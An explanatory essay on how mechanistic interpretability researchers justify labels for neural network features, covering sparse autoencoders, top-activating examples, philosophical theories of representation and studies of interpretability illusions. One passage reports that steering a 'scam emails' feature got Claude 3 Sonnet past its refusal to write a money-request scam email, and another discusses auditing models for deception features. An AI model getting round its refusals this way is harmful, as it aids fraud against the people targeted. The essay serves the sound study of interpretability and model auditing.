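# What evidence justifies saying that a neural network feature means something

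## Features, activations and labels

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network behaves by working out what its components do and how they interact. Much of this work consists of naming components. For example, a researcher finds a component of a language model that becomes active on passages about bridges, labels it "bridges", and from then on treats it as the part of the model that has to do with bridges. Whether the evidence justifies treating it that way depends on how the researcher chose the label.

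### Neurons and directions

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A neuron is one position in such a list. Its activation is the number at that position for a given input, and the neuron "fires" when that number is above zero. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a neuron has a separate activation at each token.

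A layer with 512 neurons therefore produces 512 numbers per token. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with 512 dimensions, which researchers call activation space. Each neuron is one axis of this space, but researchers can study other directions too. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, say 0.6 of one and 0.8 of another. To calculate its activation, you multiply each neuron's activation by that neuron's share and add up the products. Some directions seem to carry meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the best-known example, which comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives approximately the list for "queen".

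Some neurons come close to responding to a single recognisable property of the input, such as the neurons in image models that respond to curves. Many others respond to several unrelated properties, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

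The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but Bereska and Gavves (2024) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, in which the presence of one property produces a faint false signal along the directions for others. Interference does little harm if the properties are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a tiny network trained to represent five properties in two dimensions. The network represented only the two most important properties,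 at right angles, when all five occurred often, but it added others at closer angles when the properties were rare. A neuron in such a network contributes to many directions, so it fires for unrelated things.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron fires for several properties. Bricken and colleagues consider a single neuron and four equally common properties that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training would therefore favour a neuron that fires for two properties, even though no directions overlap.

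### Sparse autoencoders

If the units worth naming are directions, someone has to find them, and an activation space contains infinitely many. The most popular tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. In its simplest form it comes to two equations. The encoder works out how active each feature is:

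f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

The decoder then rebuilds the original activations:

x ≈ Σ f_i(x) d_i + b

Here x is the list of activations at one token, in one layer of the model under study, and i is the number of a feature in the dictionary. The encoder weights w_i are a list as long as x, and w_i · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bias b_i is a single number that sets how large this total must be before the feature switches on. ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, f_i(x), is the feature's activation. In the decoder, d_i is the feature's direction in activation space (an arrow of length one), and Σ adds up the contributions of all the features. The baseline b is a list of numbers that is the same for every token.

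Suppose the layer has three neurons, and a feature has weights (1.5, −0.5, 1) and a bias of −1.5. At a token where the neurons' values are (2, 1, 0), the total is 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1.5 = 1, so the feature's activation is 1 and the decoder adds 1 × d_i to the reconstruction. At a token where the values are (0.5, 1, 0.5), the total is −0.75, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature adds nothing.

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature activations. The penalty pushes most feature activations to zero at any given token, which is why the name includes "sparse". Sparsity is also necessary because thousands of feature activations can be recovered from a few hundred neurons only if nearly all of those feature activations are zero.

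The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its activations. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) from the same group trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on a middle layer of a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

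The decoder equation is only approximate. In Sonnet, the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary is also not unique, because its size, the strength of the penalty and the choice of training text all affect which features come out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns against assuming that an SAE reveals "the" feature basis of a network.

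### How a feature gets its label

This training doesn't specify bridges, or any other subject, for a feature to represent. It produces numbered features, which someone has to name afterwards.

Take an invented feature, number 2,071 in the dictionary of some language model. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records the activation of feature 2,071 at every token, and sorts the passages by the highest activation in each. The passages at the head of the list are the feature's top-activating examples. An extract might look like this, with the token of highest activation in bold:

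| Rank | Passage | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the old suspension **bridge** sways in a high wind | 9.4 |
| 2 | engineers closed the **bridge** to lorries in March | 9.1 |
| 3 | we walked across the **bridge** before breakfast | 8.8 |
| 20 | a stone **bridge** of three arches, now in ruins | 7.2 |

The researcher reads the twenty passages that activate the feature most strongly, sees that they all mention a bridge, and labels the feature "bridges". Twenty is realistic because Templeton and colleagues illustrate each of their features with passages from its top twenty. One of those features responds to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The same feature may also activate more weakly on thousands of other tokens that nobody examines.

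No team can read 34 million lists. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline in which a language model writes the labels and further tests score them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes the dominant approach as inferring a feature's meaning from the contexts in which it activates, using a language model to read those contexts at scale. The reasoning is the same whether a person or a language model reads them.

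A label of this kind is based only on when the feature activates. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes descriptions of what causes a component to activate from descriptions of what happens in the network afterwards, and treats both as hypotheses that still need validation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a feature's name means the feature is on when the concept is true, and that researchers have to intervene on the feature to learn whether the model also uses it.

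### What rests on a label

People act on feature labels, for example in steering, which means setting a feature's activation artificially high while the model runs. By default, Claude 3 Sonnet refused a request to write an email asking someone for money. When Templeton and colleagues held the activation of a feature labeled "scam emails" at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote the email and asked for a million dollars. Anyone who wants to steer a model deliberately has to choose among millions of features, and they use the labels to choose.

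Audits depend on labels too. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is misleading its users might watch for activity in features whose labels mention deception. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that one of the field's major hopes is to detect unsafe processing that outward behaviour doesn't reveal. If the label is wrong, the auditor may raise a false alarm, or clear a model because a feature that never tracked deception stayed inactive.

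Researchers also use feature labels to interpret what a model is "thinking". Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet a set of questions such as "How do you feel?" and looked for the features that fired most strongly across them. The labels included immaterial beings like ghosts and souls, people who reply "I'm fine" without meaning it, and artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The researchers caution that such activity does not imply malicious goals or consciousness, and that a model might use features for emotion to tell a user that it has none. They suggest that the model's representation of itself draws on stock ideas about AI, but even this cautious reading assumes that the labels are roughly right.

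### Vehicle and content

So far "feature" has meant something inside the network. Researchers also use the word for something in the input, and sometimes use both senses in one paper. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, written by a philosopher for interpretability researchers, collects examples. In *Zoom In*, an early work on tracing computations through image models, Olah, Goh and colleagues (2020) write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of parts of a network. Elhage and colleagues imagine an ideal neuron that fires only when a particular visual feature, such as a dog's snout, is present. Here the feature is a property of the picture.

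Philosophers of mind have a pair of terms for this. The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational item that does the representing; its content is what the representation is about. The ink lines on a map are a vehicle, and the roads and rivers they depict are the content. For feature 2,071 the vehicle is a direction in one layer's activation space. Its content, if it has one, might be bridges. The confusion goes away if "feature" names only the vehicle, whether that is a single neuron or an SAE direction, and "content" names the property it stands for. (Some researchers avoid the clash by calling SAE features "latents".)

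A researcher can know the vehicle exactly, printing d_2071 to as many decimal places as the computer holds, and still be unsure of its content, because neither the numbers nor the training contains any mention of bridges. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a vehicle carry one content rather than another. The label is separate from both the vehicle and the content. It is a phrase that someone writes, in their own vocabulary, as a guess at the content. Bereska and Gavves prefer a definition that doesn't require features to match human concepts, and if they are right, some contents may have no good English label.

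### Three ways to support a label

The list-based argument is that a feature represents what its top-activating examples have in common. In the invented case, the argument is that feature 2,071 represents bridges because the twenty inputs that activate it most strongly all mention a bridge.

The eliminative argument starts with several candidate readings of a feature and settles on one because the other candidates have failed. The candidates might be bridges, the English word "bridge", and large structures of any kind. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a way to automate something close to this, using a language-model agent that proposes competing explanations of a feature and tests them on targeted prompts.

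A mechanistic account describes how earlier parts of the network compute the feature and how later parts use it. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) separates this task from characterising what the feature represents. For feature 2,071, a mechanistic account might trace the activation back to earlier features for the word "bridge" and for rivers, and forward to a rise in the probability that the model's next word is "span".

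## Stating what is being claimed

A researcher might support the sentence "feature 2,071 represents bridges" by listing the examples that activate the feature most strongly, ruling out rival readings or giving a mechanistic account. People use that sentence to make at least five different claims, and whether any of this evidence is good enough depends on which claim they mean.

| Claim about feature 2,071 | Finding that would refute it |
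|---|---|
| When it fires strongly, the passage mentions a bridge | It fires strongly on passages with no bridge in them |
| The bridge makes it fire | It goes on firing after someone swaps the bridge for a ferry and leaves the rest of the passage alone |
| It fires for bridges in general | It stays at zero for viaducts, or for a bridge that the passage describes without using the word |
| It fires for nothing else | It also fires, perhaps weakly, for recipes |
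| The network uses it as information about bridges | Later layers make the same predictions about bridges whatever its activation |

The top twenty passages are direct evidence for the claim about strong firing, but they don't settle the other claims in the table, which don't all follow from one another either. A feature that fired only for the Golden Gate Bridge would fire only for bridges but miss nearly all of them. A feature that fired for every bridge and every recipe would be general but not exclusive. A feature could also track bridges perfectly without any later layer using it.

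### Causality, generality, purity and family

In 2020, researchers studying curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier made an early attempt to separate claims of this kind. They thought it fairly easy to show that when one of these neurons fires strongly, the image reliably contains a curve. They expected more dispute over four further claims, which they called causality, generality, purity and family.

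Causality means that the neuron responds to the curve itself and not to something that tends to accompany curves. Many of the images that most excited one of the neurons were pictures of clocks, so it might have been responding to clocks instead. It would count against causality if the neuron still responded to a clock after someone had painted out the clock's round edge, or if it didn't respond to a plain drawn arc.

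Generality means the neuron responds to curves of many radii, whatever their brightness, texture or colour. This claim would be false if the neuron fired only for tight curves, or only for dark curves on a light background.

Purity means that the neuron has no meaningful second function. Finding a separate class of images that also activates it, such as cat faces, would refute purity. The researchers did not count weak responses to straight edges and angles against purity, because they saw them as a natural extension of how the network detects curves. Purity in this sense is therefore a weaker claim than that the neuron fires for nothing else, and it relies on a view of how the neuron works.

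The Family claim is that the neurons together cover every orientation a curve can have. An orientation to which none of them responded would refute it, but finding such an orientation requires checking all the neurons. Saying that an SAE dictionary has a feature for each month of the year is the same kind of claim.

Whether a neuron is pure also depends on what it is supposed to represent. In a later layer, the researchers found a neuron that seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also had confusing responses at two other angles. The images that excited it showed the tops of cups and pans, seen at a slant. The neuron may well be a pure detector of tilted circles, even though it is an impure curve detector, and the researchers treated the choice between these descriptions as a judgement call.

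### The information-based view and the disjunction problem

Counting a feature's firings can't settle whether it means "curve" or "tilted circle". Settling that requires a view of what makes a system's state about one thing rather than another. Philosophers of mind have debated such views for decades, mostly using brains as their example.

The simplest view is that a state is about whatever it carries information about. Its best-known champion was the philosopher Fred Dretske, according to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue in which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and a colleague named Steve explain the philosophers' difficulties to interpretability researchers. Wentworth thinks that most interpretability methods work in the same spirit, because they look for activations that go up when a property is present. The standard measure is mutual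 information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Z is a property of the input, such as whether a picture shows a horse, and h is the activation. H(Z) is your uncertainty about Z, in bits, before you know the activation, and H(Z | h) is your average uncertainty after you know it.

As an account of content, this is too broad. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, points out that on this view your heart rate represents your excitement. It would also mean that a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one simultaneously represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) retells a related point from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A dog sets off brain activity through reflected light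 and an image on the retina, and nothing in that causal chain singles out the dog as the content. For feature 2,071, the chain runs from bridges through people's writing about bridges to the word "bridge" in the input.

Fodor's deeper problem, which he called the disjunction problem, concerns mistakes. Someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. The cow has set off the brain state that horses normally set off, and we would like to say that the state means "horse" and is wrong this time. But the state occurs in response to cows at night as well as horses. If its content is whatever it carries information about, it seems to mean "horse or cow at night", which would make it correct in this case.

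Suppose that out of 100 pictures, 50 show horses, 10 show cows at night and 40 show neither, and that a feature fires for all the horses and all the night cows but for nothing else. Without the feature, the uncertainty about whether a picture shows a horse is 1 bit. If the feature is silent, there is no horse. If it fires, the chance of a horse is 50 in 60, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The average over all 100 pictures is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 bits, so the feature carries 0.61 bits of information about horses. It carries 0.97 bits about "horse or cow at night", which is all the information there is about that property, because the feature fires exactly when the property is present. If we take a feature to mean whatever it carries the most information about, we will therefore choose "horse or cow at night" over "horse", and the feature will never count as wrong.

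Baker and colleagues make the same point with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right. But the wearer's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so the amount of information they carry is no reason to call them misrepresentations.

### The answer from function

To call a state wrong, one needs a standard that it can fail to meet. The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan found such a standard in biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why creatures with hearts survived. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even in a heart that has stopped. Similarly, a brain state can have the function of indicating horses because earlier states of its kind indicated horses for the creatures that had them. If a cow sets it off, the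 state malfunctions, but its content is still "horse".

Philosophers call theories of this type teleosemantics, and Landau and Keren count Dretske's later work among them. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes these theories as requiring both the right history of selection in the mechanism that produces a state and the right kind of use of that state downstream.

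Neural networks did not evolve, and Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment shows why that might matter. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. Swampman's brain states work exactly like a person's, but on the classical versions of teleosemantics they have no content, because he has no ancestors and no past. The philosopher Nicholas Shea relaxes this requirement about history by counting learning, as well as natural selection, as a process that can give internal states a function. Landau and Keren report that, on Shea's view, Swampman's states would start without settled content and acquire it as he learned from his successes and failures.

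Unlike Swampman on his first day, a trained network has a history of this sort. Wentworth applies the theory directly to networks, suggesting that training may have optimised a direction, imperfectly, to fire exactly when horses are present. On this account, a researcher who wants to know what the direction represents has to find out what training selected it for as well as what it does now. Wentworth doesn't commit himself to the account, but offers it as proof that the problem has at least one kind of solution and that correlations in the finished network are not a solution.

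Readers who commented on the dialogue raised two good objections. The first is that if the training data contained no cows at night, training never penalised the feature for firing at them, and it is hard to see how past selection could make that firing a malfunction. The second is that training rewards the network as a whole, so a single component need not have a function of its own. With enough components, combined well, a network could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to an odd mixture of horses, cows at night and submarines. Polysemantic neurons are something like this, and whether the objection also applies to SAE features depends on whether training shaped each direction for a purpose.

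### When a misfiring is an error

Suppose feature 2,071 also fires on "the captain stood on the bridge". According to the table, this refutes the claim that the feature fires for nothing else. Wentworth worries that the feature would fire here too if it did represent bridges that cross rivers and the network had misread the sentence. A researcher searching for a direction that fires if and only if such a bridge is present would miss the right one, or call it polysemantic.

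The sparse autoencoder (SAE) could also cause the error. One commenter imagines a cat feature that also activates on raccoons. The model's own cat detector may wrongly respond to raccoons, or it may be accurate while the SAE has found a slightly different direction. Even if the detector in one layer does respond to raccoons, later layers may correct the error, so the model as a whole doesn't confuse the two animals.

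Another commenter argues that a horse neuron firing at a cow at night is a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, such as about what a flashlight would reveal. If the observer thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, then "horse or cow at night" describes the neuron accurately. If the observer confidently expects a horse and the light shows a cow, the observer was wrong in a plain physical sense. This commenter rejects the appeal to function, partly because people can be right or wrong about matters with no bearing on their survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

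The proposal works well for language models, because researchers can read their predictions directly. If the model treats the captain's bridge as a river crossing and raises the probability of "span" or "toll", the feature fired in error. If the model predicts "deck" and "helm" as well as it would have without the feature, the firing did no harm, which supports the broader reading that the feature stands for several things called bridges. Another commenter extends this to labels in general, suggesting that "this feature is about the Golden Gate Bridge" is shorthand for many predictions about what will happen if someone removes or amplifies the feature. Wentworth calls that much closer to his own view.

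One reason for caution is that later layers may cause a bad prediction. Baker and colleagues call this misuse, and their example is the prism glasses, where the information about the object's position is present and usable but the reach still goes wrong. The other reason is that a language model's predictions are about text. As Steve remarks in the dialogue, a model that writes "the earth is flat" may be predicting the next words well. Judged by prediction, a feature that fired for widely repeated falsehoods as if they were facts could be working perfectly.

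### Information, use and possible misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three conditions for representation and a way to test each. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Most philosophers would accept these conditions, so they can be used to judge a feature claim before philosophers agree on a theory of representation. Harding offers them as building blocks rather than a definition, since rival theories will specify them differently.

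To test whether activations carry information about a property, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and checks it on inputs it hasn't seen. The probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy in bits, can't fall below H(Z | h) in expectation, where H(Z | h) is the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known. If a property starts with 1 bit of uncertainty and the probe's expected error is 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about it. This is evidence about a pattern across many inputs, and a single activation of 9.4 can't be interpreted on its own. Model size also matters because the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and properties grows as models get larger, according to a proof cited by Landau and Keren.

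To show that a model uses information about a property, a researcher has to remove that information from the activations, leave the rest of their content alone, and find that the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, a model choosing the verb after "the man with the children" might give "is" 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural moves both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, the output has changed and may have got worse, but the model still prefers the singular just as strongly, so the result doesn't support the claim.

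The intervention must remove information about one property and leave information about others intact, and both are hard to do. Nobody knows in advance how later layers use the activations, so Harding asks that the predictions of every plausible probe for the property become less certain. Deleting feature 2,071 might remove only one of several sources of information about bridges. Probes for other properties must also give nearly the same answers as before, which is difficult when directions overlap. Harding accepts that experiments will only approximate this, and suggests training several probes per property and comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size.

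To test for misrepresentation, a researcher corrects a suspected mistake and checks whether the network does better. In Harding's example, BERT, an early language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. The explanation holds only if BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. For the captain on the bridge, the equivalent test is to remove the information that the passage mentions a river crossing and check whether the model's predictions improve. This kind of test can distinguish "horse" from "horse or cow at night", which a mutual-information score cannot, because the result depends on whether the network does better when the feature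 does not activate for the cow.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) restates the three criteria with an easier test for the last one. The test copies the information from an input that has the property into one that lacks it, then checks whether the model becomes more likely to treat the second input as if it had the property. This shows that the activations can mislead later layers. It doesn't show whether any particular misfiring in ordinary use, such as the captain's bridge example, was an error.

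Harding deliberately defines the criteria relative to a task, to avoid having to settle first whether language models can represent the world at all. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that content claims lose much of their generality if they hold only for one task. It also argues that misrepresentation need not explain failure, because a mostly inaccurate representation can support reliable success. Baker and colleagues describe such a case, in which an animal may do best with a state that signals "predator nearby" far more often than predators are present, because fleeing needlessly is much less harmful than staying put when the predator is real.

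Other recent work sorts claims by the evidence behind them. Baker and colleagues distinguish representations that only carry information, those in a format the system could use, and those it does use. Many neuroscience and machine learning results belong to the middle group, because a simple decoder can extract the property but nobody has intervened to test whether the system uses it. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they thought about representations in terms of use but published on potential use, and none reported the reverse. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) draws similar distinctions for location: a researcher may recover it from a model's activations, which is all a successful probe establishes, the model may itself use it to tell places apart, or the model may infer routes from it.

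Even good evidence that a network uses a feature can leave open what the feature represents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that what a state represents depends on which algorithm the system carries out, and that loose standards for matching a system to an algorithm allow too many possible contents. Baker and colleagues give an example from biology. Researchers have known for decades that part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls the snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects".

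## Reading the list of strongest inputs

The step from a list of top-activating examples to a label feels so natural that it's easy to overlook how much it assumes. Written out for feature 2,071, the list-based argument looks like this:

1. In this dataset, the twenty passages that activate the feature most strongly all mention a bridge.
2. The feature responds to the same thing when it fires weakly as when it fires strongly.
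3. The dataset resembles the text to which people will apply the label.
4. The bridge is what makes the feature fire, rather than something else that the twenty passages have in common.
5. Therefore, the feature responds to bridges.

Only the first line is an observation; the next three are assumptions, and each can fail independently. If the feature fires strongly for bridges and weakly for recipes, the strongest inputs are a poor guide to the weaker ones. If the dataset consists of news reports, the list can't show what the feature does on poetry or computer code. Twenty passages about bridges may also share a topic such as civil engineering, a type of sentence, or just the word "bridge", and the feature might be responding to any of these.

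Even if all three assumptions hold, a researcher can conclude only that the feature responds to bridges. To say that it represents them, the researcher also needs the evidence about use and error that Harding's conditions require.

### A perfect top twenty with 30% precision

Suppose a researcher runs 100,000 passages through the model. Feature 2,071 fires on 1,000 of them, and the 20 that activate it most strongly all mention a bridge. In total, 300 of the 1,000 mention a bridge, as do 2,000 of the full 100,000.

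| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage mentions a bridge | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Passage doesn't | 700 | 97,300 | 98,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fit the label, here 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Recall is the share of passages fitting the label that make the feature fire, here 300 out of 2,000, or 15%. The researcher has read the passages for 20 of the 1,000 firings, or 2%, and cannot infer either figure from them.

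The label has some value, because bridges are fifteen times as common in the passages that activate the feature (30%) as in the whole corpus (2%). But if someone used the feature to detect bridges, it would be wrong 70% of the times it fired and would miss 85% of the bridges.

The top twenty passages are misleading because they aren't a random sample. If twenty passages were picked at random from the 1,000 firings, about six would mention a bridge, and the chance that all twenty would is less than one in a billion. If a researcher did pick twenty at random and all of them mentioned a bridge, she could be 95% confident that the precision was above about 86%, which is a much stronger claim than the top twenty can support.

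It helps to break the firings down by strength. Suppose they look like this:

| Activation | Passages | Mention a bridge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 3 to 6 | 250 | 130 | 52% |
| Below 3 | 700 | 120 | 17% |

Weak firings arguably count less against the label than strong ones, because superposition should produce faint false signals and a feature adds to an SAE's reconstruction in proportion to its activation. We can allow for this by weighting each passage by its activation. Suppose the average activation is 8 in the top band, 4 in the middle and 1 at the bottom, both for passages with a bridge and for those without. The precision then rises from 30% to about 50%. But the top band still supplies only about a fifth of the feature's total activation, so most of what the feature adds to the reconstruction comes from passages the researcher hasn't read.

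The middle band might also reveal a second function. If 4e:55, the image-model neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, responded slightly more strongly to cats, its top twenty inputs might all be cats.

### Random directions and changing datasets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave one of the first warnings about such lists in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. From images that a network hadn't trained on, they found the ones that activated a single neuron most strongly, then did the same for random directions. In a network that read handwritten digits, one neuron's list consisted of digits with a diagonal straight stroke, and one random direction's list consisted of digits with a loop at the lower left. The random directions seemed just as easy to interpret as the neurons, in both this network and AlexNet, a classifier for photographs.

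Szegedy and colleagues judged the lists by eye and reported no counts, so their comparison is weak evidence that neurons and random directions are equally readable. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that neurons match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. But a few clearly coherent lists from randomly chosen directions are enough to undermine the list-based argument.

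In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison for language, this time with counts. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For a given neuron or random direction, they picked the ten sentences in each collection with the highest activation. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn.

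Both annotators found a pattern in the top-activating sentences for 80% of the 25 neurons and 82% of the 33 random directions, but in only 14% of the 29 random sets of sentences. Although they disagreed about another 38% of the random sets, the low figure shows that the patterns in the top-activating sentences were mostly real. These patterns were not evidence that a neuron had a special meaning, because random directions produced them just as often.

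The patterns also changed with the collection. On Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, characters pulled documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher with only one of these collections would have labelled the neuron confidently, but the label would have depended on the collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

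Their explanation is mainly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together in activation space, so the sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be near one another and therefore alike. The four collections also occupy separate regions of the space, so the farthest sentences in one collection have little in common with the farthest in another. Unusual sentences make this worse. The 1% of Quora questions that lay farthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of the lists. But the effect persisted when the researchers removed such outliers, so outliers can't be the whole cause.

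Some directions did have a stable relation to words. The researchers divided the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by activation and counted common words in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in all four collections. By chance, 1.7% of pairs would show such a trend in a single collection, and almost none would in all four. The method could find these trends because it used the whole range of activations, while a list of ten inputs covers only the strongest.

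These results come from one layer of an old model, and from whole sentences rather than single tokens. SAE training also selects directions that help rebuild the activations, so an SAE feature isn't a random direction. But the geometric explanation doesn't depend on how researchers chose the direction. They should expect readable lists wherever similar inputs lie close together, even from directions that mean nothing.

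### Synthesised images and a mathematical limit

Researchers who study image models can synthesise the strongest input instead of searching a dataset for it. They start with random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation, which often produces a recognisable picture. This method is called feature visualisation. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) set out to make it produce misleading pictures.

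Geirhos and colleagues began with a neuron that responds to feathers and added a small circuit, including a classifier that recognises synthetic images. When the input is a photograph, the new output neuron still responds to feathers. While someone is synthesising an image, the circuit makes the output copy a neuron for doughnuts instead, so the final picture shows a doughnut. Another version produces the Mona Lisa. Making every neuron in the last layer produce the wrong picture lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made all 512 neurons in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

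Ordinary training is unlikely to build a circuit like that, so the researchers also tested an unmodified network. They compared its activations for a synthetic image of something, such as a cat, with its activations for photographs of the same thing. In the first two thirds of the layers, activations for the synthetic cat resembled those for cat photographs about as much as activations for photographs of unrelated things did. The network produced a high activation for "cat" through largely different processing, so the synthetic image is doubtful evidence about how it handles real cats.

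Top-activating examples from a dataset avoid this problem because they are real inputs. But Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general result about maxima. Suppose a feature's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and you know which input gives 10 and which gives 0. If you guess 5 for every other input, your error is at most 5. No other way of using those two inputs can guarantee a smaller error, even if you also know that the function is a trained neural network, because for any such function there is another with the same maximum and minimum on which the method fails.

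The theorem concerns the worst case, and a list of twenty inputs contains more information than a single maximum. Real features may well behave more predictably than the functions in the proof. Researchers can study whether they do by using methods from psychology.

### Whether people can predict a neuron's response

If a list of examples shows people what a neuron responds to, it should help them predict how the neuron will respond to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on units in an image classifier, where a unit is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. Participants looked at images that activated a unit most and least strongly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They chose correctly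 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images. Guessing would have given 50%, and participants who saw no examples did little better. Experts did no better than lay people.

This is the best evidence for reading lists of strongest inputs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then ran the same kind of test on nine models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), covering 767 units and collecting more than 130,000 responses. Participants were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs.

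But the task was easy by design, because one of the two new photographs was among those that activated the unit most and the other was among those that activated it least. A high score therefore shows that the strongest examples help people recognise other very strong examples, but it provides little evidence about activations in between. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that performance falls sharply when the photographs are less extreme.

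Participants could also succeed by elimination. If the least activating examples all show corn, you can reject the new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps by replacing the most activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. If elimination didn't help, participants should have scored 50%. Across two of the nine models tested, they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32. The original scores were 83% and 80%, so the most activating examples had added roughly 23 and 27 percentage points, and the ResNet-50, which had seemed easier to interpret, was the harder of the two.

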